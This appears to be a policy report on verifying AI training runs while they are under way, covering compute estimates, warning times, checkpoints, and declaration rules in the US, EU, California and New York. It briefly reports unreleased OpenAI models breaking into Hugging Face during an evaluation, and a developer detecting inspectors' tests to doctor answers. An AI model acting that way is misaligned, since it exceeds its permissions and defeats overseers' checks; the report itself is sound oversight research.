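# Monitoring AI training runs while they are under way: declarations, electricity use and checkpoints as warning signals

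## What happens before, during and after a training run

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's internal numbers, called weights. For the largest models, it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Monitoring a run while it is under way means gathering evidence about what the developer is training, early enough for someone to stop a run that breaks a rule. The evidence comes from the developer's report that it plans or has started a run (a declaration), the site's electricity use, and the copies of the partly trained model that developers save along the way (checkpoints). A national regulator, a treaty body, or an independent evaluator whom a company has let in may assess this evidence.

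Inspectors look at computation because it requires chips that fill buildings and consume power, whereas a data set or an algorithm fits on a disk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that outsiders can count computing power and withhold it, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The training period matters because once a run has produced a model, its holder can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*.

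Shavit's paper also gave the idea its present shape. He proposed that governments use the chips to check compliance with rules on large training runs, by having the chips occasionally record a trace of the weights they held. His precedent was nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out six largely independent ways of checking, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, and judged that cheats could probably get round the technical ones until researchers made substantial progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) extended the question from training runs to the research that makes them more efficient. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers asked the US government to back tools for pacing the automation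 of AI research, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signatories disagreed about what those tools should be. Anthropic's chief executive published his own pacing plan in September, and OpenAI proposed common limits in November. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month.

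### One model from purchase to release

A developer that wants to train a model larger than any it has made needs chips, and quite often someone else buys them. *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, because most leading developers do not own the chips they train on. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. An outsider who sees a large order from one of them can infer that capacity is coming, but almost nothing about whose model will use it.

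The owners of AI chips are easier to identify than the chips' locations. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but the facilities it identified housed only 15% of the total (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

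Construction comes next and is the most visible step. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks it through satellite images and permits, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the tracked sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10 megawatts or more, enough for some 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit). An outsider can estimate a site's maximum computing capacity from its size but can't tell its purpose, since developers may use the same halls to experiment on, train and deploy models, as Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes.

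Once the chips are running, the developer begins pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data.

A *weight* is one of the adjustable numbers in the formula that a model computes. For example, a formula that estimates a flat's monthly rent as 12 times its floor area plus 200 has two weights, 12 and 200. Training adjusts both in small steps until the estimates are close to real rents. A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so developers split them into shards, each a list of millions or billions of values, and put one shard on each chip.

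Each small adjustment to the model requires arithmetic. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication, and a training run's size is measured by its total FLOP. According to Shavit's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 chip at full speed performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so one chip would need almost ten years to repeat the run, and a thousand chips would need less than four days.

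*Loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts data held back from its training. The loss on each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, given the text before it, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Developers average this over a large held-out set. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses, measured on the company's own code, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to settle open problems in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. A small drop in loss can accompany a very large gain in what a model can do.

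A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment during training. A developer that saves one every night of a sixty-day run can restart from the latest after a crash. An inspector who obtains the checkpoint from night thirty can load and test it like any other model.

Loss curves and checkpoints stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them, so the main sign of pretraining visible from outside is electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that large runs produce a sustained high draw, but that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can look the same on a meter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers devote to research, training and serving customers. These figures help with the general picture but cannot show when a particular run began.

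The developer then shapes the pretrained model for use, a stage called post-training. Much of this is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model produces attempts, something scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, the model writes a hundred versions of a program to sort a list, a test script runs each one, and the update makes versions like those that passed more likely.

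This phase can change a model greatly while barely changing its loss. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are close together on the company's graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. His reading assumes the points are comparable, which he himself questions because the models split text into fragments differently. Still, an inspector who stops monitoring when pretraining ends takes a considerable risk. Outsiders also get no signal that the second phase has begun, since it requires no new construction.

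After training, the developer has a working model that the public has not seen. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data and score outputs for a smaller one. SemiAnalysis said the model had performed well, whereas Bloomberg and The Information had reported that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, was disappointed with its recent large training runs. Outsiders had little evidence beyond these conflicting accounts and the disappearance of a line about a coming release from Anthropic's website. More alarmingly, a model can do damage before its release. The Decoder reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing, including an unreleased one more capable than its public models, broke into the AI platform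 Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

Outsiders can test the model for themselves only after its release. Baker and colleagues warn that even then a dishonest developer might recognise an inspector's queries and doctor the answers, and that the model's good behaviour in public reveals little about how it was trained or what else the developer runs in private.

### Timeliness and accuracy

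A signal can come too late to help an inspector, or it can be wrong. A signal's timeliness is its warning time, the time between its confirmation and the last point at which action can still prevent the outcome.

The warning period begins when an inspector confirms a suspicious signal. If an odd power reading arrives on day 10 of a run and the inspector needs until day 25 to rule out innocent explanations, the warning period begins on day 25. Its end depends on what the inspector wants to prevent. If the aim is to stop a model of a certain size from ever existing, and the run will reach that size on day 40, there are fifteen days to act. If the aim is only to keep the model off the market, the inspector has until release. The earlier end date is safer to plan around because weights are easy to copy.

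Baker and colleagues think checks can generally detect a violation several times faster if spending on them rises by about the same factor. They see little point in saving a few hours, however, because requests for clarification and political deliberation take days.

A signal's accuracy depends on how often it flags permitted runs (false alarms) and how often it fails to flag runs that break the rule (misses). False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because most runs are lawful. If two of 200 large runs in a year broke the rule, a signal that caught 90% of breaches and wrongly flagged 5% of permitted runs would flag about twelve runs, ten of them permitted. An inspector who halted a run on that signal alone would usually be halting a permitted one, which is a reason to treat the signal as grounds for a closer look.

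How much error to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the test-ban talks of 1963, when instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

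The two standards conflict, because an inspector who waits for better evidence has less time to give warning. Shavit's worked example sets a target for each, a 90% chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end. To catch a run before it finishes, he suggests setting the alarm threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling chips continually. A lower threshold requires more inspections. For an owner of 100,000 chips, his table lists about 770 chip inspections a year to catch runs of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 3,000 to catch runs a quarter as large.

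### Three rules and the evidence each one needs

Whether an alarm is false depends on the rule in force, and the proposals contain three that an inspector could easily confuse.

The bluntest is a ban on any run above a compute threshold, a set number of FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats it openly as a stand-in. Ideally the rule would ban dangerous development, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write such a rule, so the report settles for checking that chips are not doing large training runs. The evidence is a sum: how many chips, how fast, for how long, and whether they were all working on the same model. The inspector need not know what the model can do. The last item in the sum is the difficult one. A cluster may serve commercial products and military programmes alongside training, and a developer can spread one run over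 several firms or countries so that each share looks small. Nor is there any breach until the total crosses the line, so an inspector who wants to act earlier has to argue from the run's pace and its declared plan. (A cap on the chips that a state or company may *own* is a different and simpler matter. As Baker and colleagues note, it requires no evidence about use.)

Under a rule against runs without safeguards, one of two physically identical runs can be lawful and the other unlawful. *Proving the Negative* imagines a US–China agreement of this kind, which allows large runs if the developer declares them in advance and submits to monitoring. Power readings and chip counts can show only that a run is big enough for the rule to apply. Judging whether it complies requires evidence of the developer's conduct: a dated declaration, test results from agreed points in the run, security arrangements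 and staff accounts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the Anthropic plan of September, proposes "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, which suits this rule well because they would examine training processes as well as finished models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an automatic check, in which the chips stop training if a required evaluation has not taken place. Inspectors can establish a breach early, since a developer that starts an undeclared run breaks the rule on the first day.

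A limit on capability is the hardest kind to enforce during training, because the evidence has to come from the model itself. Shavit cautioned in 2023 that extrapolating from a run's size could not reliably predict what the resulting model would be able to do, and more efficient algorithms keep changing how much capability a given number of FLOP produces. Loss is a better guide than size, but OpenAI has said it was not at all clear beforehand that its models would acquire their cyber and mathematical abilities at the loss values where they did. The remaining option is to test checkpoints repeatedly, continuing through post-training. These tests give little warning, because they can confirm a forbidden ability only once the model has it or is close to it.

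A regulator could combine these rules. Shavit gives the example of a rule that once a model has had more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on writing code, the developer may not train it past a score of Y on benchmark Z. To enforce this, an inspector would need training records to check the amount of reinforcement learning and a working copy of the unfinished model to test its score.

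## How much warning time a run leaves

An inspector who wants to stop a run must first estimate how long it will last:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's maximum speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach over the whole run. It is always well below 1 because chips sit idle while data moves between them and while engineers fix faults. SemiAnalysis estimated that the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, could reach at most about 60% utilisation when training language models, even with every optimisation developed in 2022.

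GPT-4 is a useful test of estimating training compute from hardware, because outsiders know roughly which chips trained it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data pointing to about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At one-third utilisation, the cluster would have performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 95 days. Epoch AI lists the same total. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since Epoch's estimate probably rests on the same leak, and a utilisation of one half would have given 3.2 × 10²⁵. Still, the method gets the total right to well within a factor of two. The European Commission (2025) also includes a hardware-based approach in the annex on training compute to its guidelines for general-purpose models.

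A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation takes about 33 days, because the chips together perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP, half the size of GPT-4's run, early on day 4.

That estimate assumes the chips work with 16-bit numbers. An H100 handles less precise 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that, to the best of Epoch's knowledge, most frontier runs now use them. If a rule counts FLOP without specifying the precision, an inspector would then have about 17 days instead of 33. Higher utilisation also shortens the run. At 60%, the 16-bit run would take 19 days. An inspector who wants a safe estimate should therefore assume 8-bit numbers and high utilisation.

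### The same run on a 2026 site

The largest sites now have about ten times as many H100-equivalents as that example. A site's H100-equivalents are the number of H100s that would match its peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reached 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026. It had 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and some older chips. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 1,475,000. The times below assume 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation (one third for GPT-4's cluster).

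| Computer | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster (25,000 A100s) | 45 days | 445 days | 12 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.3 days | 33 days | 331 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 8 hours | 3.2 days | 32 days |
| Colossus 2 | 5 hours | 2.2 days | 22 days |

A run that would have occupied GPT-4's cluster for over a year could now finish in about three days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, similarly calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month in December 2025. He expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about one every three hours.

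These times are close to the fastest possible because they are for a run that uses the whole site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that operators can split a site among many jobs and customers. Colossus 2 has three users, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its first cluster had about 110,000 processors, equivalent in computing power to 278,000 H100s, and a run using only that cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

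The site estimates are also uncertain. Epoch expects its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and where it infers chip counts from power, the error carries over into the estimated duration. Power alone is a poor guide to speed. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power capacity than Abilene (1,037 against 824 megawatts) but less computing capacity, 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. It would take four days to complete the run that Abilene could finish in 3.2.

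### How long developers take in practice

Developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models in about the same time. In Epoch's table of published run lengths, all six language models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP took between 89 and 104 days.

| Model | Developer | Total FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
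| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, but its training run was five days shorter. The table has no run length for any model of this size released after February 2025, so it is unclear whether runs still last about three months.

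One reason runs don't go on much longer is that algorithms and chips keep improving, so a developer that starts later gets more from the same money. Beyond a certain length, it does better to wait. Epoch AI estimates this limit at about nine months, with a range of 6 to 14. It also finds that frontier run lengths have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which would bring them to the limit around 2027. The six runs above give little support to that projection, since much of the growth from GPT-3's 15 days in 2020 came before them.

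No comparable limit stops a developer from going faster. ByteDance's MegaScale run took 21 days, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi took 180 days to train Falcon-180B with almost the same computation (3.9 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively). Epoch believes that, with some engineering effort, developers can also speed up a run after it has started by adding newly acquired chips. If the 33-day run above moved from 100,000 to 300,000 H100s on day 10, it would finish on day 18.

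A developer training the largest model it can has good reasons not to give most of its chips to that run. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments, and that this "would be pretty irresponsible". But a developer with a fixed target uses the same number of chip-days whether it spreads the work over a month or clears a site of other work and finishes in three days. If it expected an inspection, it would choose the three days, provided its engineers could keep that many chips working together.

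The warning time therefore depends on how the rule's limit compares with the capacity of the largest sites. A developer building the largest model it can will probably take about three months. A developer that wants only to pass 10²⁶ FLOP needs a few days, and that time is falling because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the limit is meant to represent a certain level of capability, it would also have to fall about threefold each year, because Epoch estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result at that rate. Together the two trends would shorten the time available about tenfold each year. Neither trend is sure to last, but inspectors should not expect this year's timetable to work next year.

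### What is left after checking and deciding

Suppose an inspector needs two days to notice a suspicious run, seven to confirm it, five to get a decision, and one for the halt to take effect. These figures are assumptions, and fairly optimistic for a case between governments. The inspector has a confirmed signal on day 9, and the run stops on day 15. The decision and the halt must fit within the warning time, which here ends when the run crosses the limit.

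| Site and limit | Run crosses the limit | Warning time | Spare time after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 10²⁶ FLOP | day 33 | 24 days | 18 days |
| 100,000 H100s, 10²⁵ FLOP | day 3.3 | none | none |
| Stargate Abilene, 10²⁷ FLOP | day 32 | 23 days | 17 days |
| Stargate Abilene, 10²⁶ FLOP | day 3.2 | none | none |

In the second and fourth cases, the inspector confirms the breach almost six days after it happens. The other two cases seem to leave ample time, but if the developer uses 8-bit numbers, the spare time shrinks to less than two days in both. A single appeal or a dispute over site access would use that up.

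A run on about 220,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or about 110,000 using 8-bit numbers, reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days. If the procedure for halting a run takes 15 days, a run on more chips crosses a 10²⁶ FLOP limit before the halt takes effect. For a run using the whole Abilene site, a 15-day procedure would work only if the limit were above about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

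Lowering the alarm threshold adds only limited warning time. At Abilene, an alarm set at a tenth of the limit would go off after eight hours, leaving less than three days before the run reached the limit. An inspector who starts from evidence of the run itself cannot gain more time than the run lasts. Shavit designed his chip inspections to establish whether an owner had carried out a forbidden run "in the past few months". Such inspections may deter a developer that fears being caught, but they do not interrupt a three-day run.

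An inspector can recover the time in two ways. One is to require notice before the run starts, since a filing deadline even a week after the start would be too late here. The other is to halt the run provisionally on an unconfirmed signal and check afterwards, which leaves expensive chips idle whenever the alarm is false.

### What a halt saves

Even a halt that comes after the limit has some value if the developer was aiming well beyond it. A convenient measure is the number of doublings of compute by which the stopped run falls short of its plan:

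shortfall = log₂ (planned FLOP ÷ FLOP completed)

Stopping a run at half its planned compute leaves the model one doubling short. The shortfall is two doublings at a quarter of the planned compute, 3.3 at a tenth, and only 0.15 at 90%. In the 33-day run, the 15-day procedure stops the run at 45% of its plan, or 1.1 doublings short, while an eight-day procedure would stop it two doublings short. Halving the time to a halt adds one doubling to the shortfall for a run of any size, as long as the run is still going and its pace is steady.

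Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. At that rate, a developer stopped halfway through a training run is about five months behind where it planned to be, and one stopped a tenth of the way through is about 17 months behind. If the developer could catch up only through better algorithms, and these kept improving threefold a year, it would need seven or eight months to make up one doubling.

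This holds only while the halt lasts. The developer can resume from its latest checkpoint, and at Abilene the second half of a 10²⁶ run takes about a day and a half. If a halt lapses after a month, the developer has lost a month, and the doublings come back almost at once. The inspector therefore has to control the checkpoint or the chips for as long as the halt is meant to have an effect.

The calculation also treats the half-trained model as if it were a finished model trained with half the compute, which isn't quite right. The *learning rate* sets the size of each training step. Developers usually keep it high for much of the run and lower it towards the end, on a schedule they fix in advance. In the earlier rent formula, where the right price per square metre is 12, large steps get the weight close to 12 quickly but then leave it jumping between, say, 11 and 13 until smaller steps let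 it settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had the small steps, so it usually predicts worse than a model whose developer planned to stop there. The developer will also have chosen the number of weights to suit the full run, whereas a run planned with half the compute would normally use a smaller model.

An unfinished checkpoint may therefore look weaker in tests than the doublings suggest. This is false comfort, because anyone who has the checkpoint can lower the learning rate and train for a short while longer, which typically recovers much of the difference for a small fraction of the run's compute. When estimating what a halted developer could have within a week, an inspector should assume that it will do this. (Loss gives a more direct reading of the unfinished model than compute does, with problems of its own.)

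### Where a run starts and ends

So far the run has been treated as a single block of computation with a first and a last day, which was a fair description for most large models until about September 2024. Before then, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning effectively, which led to models that reason step by step. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, a pace that would close a 100-to-1 gap in eight months. Epoch did not expect this pace to last much more than a year, because post-training would by then take up a large part of the total compute budget.

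The shift toward post-training weakens the case for halting a run during pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spends about $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, and tripling the post-training budget is at least as useful as tripling the pretraining budget. A developer stopped one doubling short in pretraining could then make up the loss by spending a few million dollars more on post-training. Epoch thinks OpenAI did something similar by choice with GPT-5, which got better results than GPT-4.5 on many tasks from a smaller pretrained model and more post-training. This option becomes more expensive as post-training grows, because each further doubling costs more, and Transformer reported in 2025 that the costs of the two phases were becoming comparable. Developers don't publish the current split, so an inspector cannot know from outside how much of the loss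 a stopped developer could still make up cheaply.

A developer can also post-train the same pretrained model more than once, releasing one version and starting another round months later. Suppose pretraining uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and ends in January. A round of reinforcement learning in March adds 1 × 10²⁵, and a second round in June, continuing from the March version, adds 1.5 × 10²⁵. The total passes 10²⁶ during the June round, which would take about 12 hours on the whole Abilene site. No run reaches the limit if each round counts separately, but if they all count as one run, the developer breaks the rule in June, five months after the conspicuous pretraining stage ended. The warning time then depends entirely on whether someone was keeping a running total.

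European regulators count a model's successive training runs together. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same one from its first large pretraining run through all later development and use. The exception is a significant modification by another company. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, puts the threshold for such a modification at one third of the original model's compute. The guidelines therefore count all of a single developer's training but can leave out compute added by another company. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a second company could add almost 3 × 10²⁵ without the guidelines treating it as the provider of a new model, although the resulting model would have taken nearly 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

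Some computation is hard to assign to any run. Before a large run, developers use a lot of computation on experiments to find the best training recipe, and an experiment that goes well can continue as the full run. Epoch also asks whether the count for a small model should include the computation used to train a larger model that generated its data. Only the developer's records show which jobs contributed to the same weights.

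## Declaring a run: who reports what, and when

If an inspector starts the procedure for halting a run only after seeing an unusual power reading, the run can finish before the procedure does, so the developer needs to tell the inspector about the run. Declaring it takes little extra work, because the developer has to settle the run's size, location and schedule before booking the chips. The declaration's usefulness depends on when it is due and whether it is true.

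The US federal government came close to requiring advance notice of training runs, then abandoned the effort. EU law requires it in most cases. US state laws mainly concern models that are ready for release.

| | US federal rule (2023 order and 2024 proposal, both now dead) | EU AI Act, Article 52 | California (from 2026) and New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A run above 10²⁶ FLOP, under way or planned within six months; a very large cluster | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or foreseen | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
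| Deadline | 15 days after each quarter ends | Two weeks after the developer passes the threshold or knows that it will | Day of release |
| Content | Training plans, security, ownership of the weights, safety-test results | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Intended uses, limits and a summary of the risk assessment |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission | The public |
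| Penalty | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York |
| Checking | Written questions, with 30 days to answer | Requests for documents, evaluations of the model | Whistleblower protection, action by the state |

### The federal rule that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. It covered companies developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as genomes. They had to report their current and planned training, the security around it, who held the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.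 Owners of any cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ FLOP per second had to report its location and computing power. The 100,000 H100s in the 33-day example have almost exactly that peak speed.

The order gave companies no regular filing dates. The Commerce Department proposed some in September 2024, along with a duty useful to inspectors. A company that had reported a large run or cluster would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing further to report. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The maximum fine was about a third of the price of one H100, so only the threat of prison could deter companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

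### Notice under the EU AI Act

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the two-week notification period starts on the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The second makes this an early-warning rule. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press report, the duty extends to the planning phase, because training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer that has reserved 100,000 H100s for a month can hardly claim that it did not expect to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

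The notice contains little information; PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* mentions the estimated compute and how it was calculated. Article 52 does not require the developer to report the site, the chips or the schedule, which an inspector would need to check the notice against evidence from outside the company. The developer may submit arguments with the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject them. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

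The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. The Commission's other strong powers apply to the market, where it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 52 does not require developers to delay a run until the Commission answers.

A company that trains a model only for its own use might also argue that the duty does not apply to it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such an argument.

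### State laws and release

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act counts a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law does not require early notice at that point, though the definition would make a good trigger for it. The developer publishes its report when it releases the model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, so a 33-day run could begin and end between two of them.

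New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious safety incident. Developers must also register with the state, which identifies the company to officials but gives them no information about its training runs. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as a transparency measure.

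OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no point at which the company would tell a government that a run had begun. The document covers OpenAI's compliance with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Under the framework, risk assessment "may" take place during development, but the company commits to running its main set of tests before deployment. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards.

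### How late a lawful notice can be

Suppose the 33-day run starts on 2 January (day 0), passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3.3, and leads to a release on day 120.

| Rule and circumstances | Latest lawful notice | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| EU, developer allocates the chips 30 days before the start | day −16 | not started |
| Commerce proposal, developer plans the run by 31 December | day 13 | 39% complete |
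| EU, developer did not expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | day 17 | 52% complete |
| Commerce proposal, developer decides on the run on 1 January | day 103 | finished 70 days earlier |
| California and New York | day 120 | finished 87 days earlier |

The third case is unusual but possible, for instance when an experiment goes so well that the developer lets it grow into a full run. If the authority then needs the 13 days assumed earlier to confirm, decide and halt, the run stops on day 30, about an eighth of a doubling short of its plan. The fourth case is a little artificial, since developers rarely decide on a run of this size overnight. But a developer that wanted to delay its notice could record a later decision date.

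The same run takes 3.2 days on the entire Abilene site, and only the first case gives any warning there. The EU's reporting deadline, two weeks after a run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall 11 days after the run ended.

The deadline therefore has to be set a certain number of days before the run starts. Thirty days would cover the 13-day procedure and leave some room for a dispute. Plans do change, which is the usual objection to such a deadline. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Under a 30-day rule, the company would have had to file in October and then correct one date.

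### Assessment before training

Anthropic announced that delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei (2026) also calls for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing of the frontier. He notes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for models on sale. The November plan also includes assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

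The proposed blocking power has also expanded from release to training. Anthropic's draft bill of October would have let the government block a model's release if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported. In the November version, according to InfoCom, the government could also block training when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes this as a power to halt development temporarily.

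An assessment before training has to forecast a model's capabilities from the planned compute and the previous model's results, and such forecasts are unreliable. In practice, the government would probably refuse new runs by developers whose current model had already passed a capability limit, until that model's safeguards were good enough. This is easier to administer because the evidence comes from a finished model, but it would do little about a newcomer with no previous model to test.

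The blogger thezvi supports the assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own decisions. His worry is fair for assessments, which consist mostly of judgement, but it applies less to a declaration of chips, dates and FLOP, because an outsider can show that a number is wrong.

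Congress has not settled any of this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a September draft that would also override state AI laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to preempt only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress legislate on transparency in automated AI research, and lists risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and specifications of model behaviour. The list omits advance notice of runs, although this would be among the easiest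 items to write into law.

### Permission under a treaty

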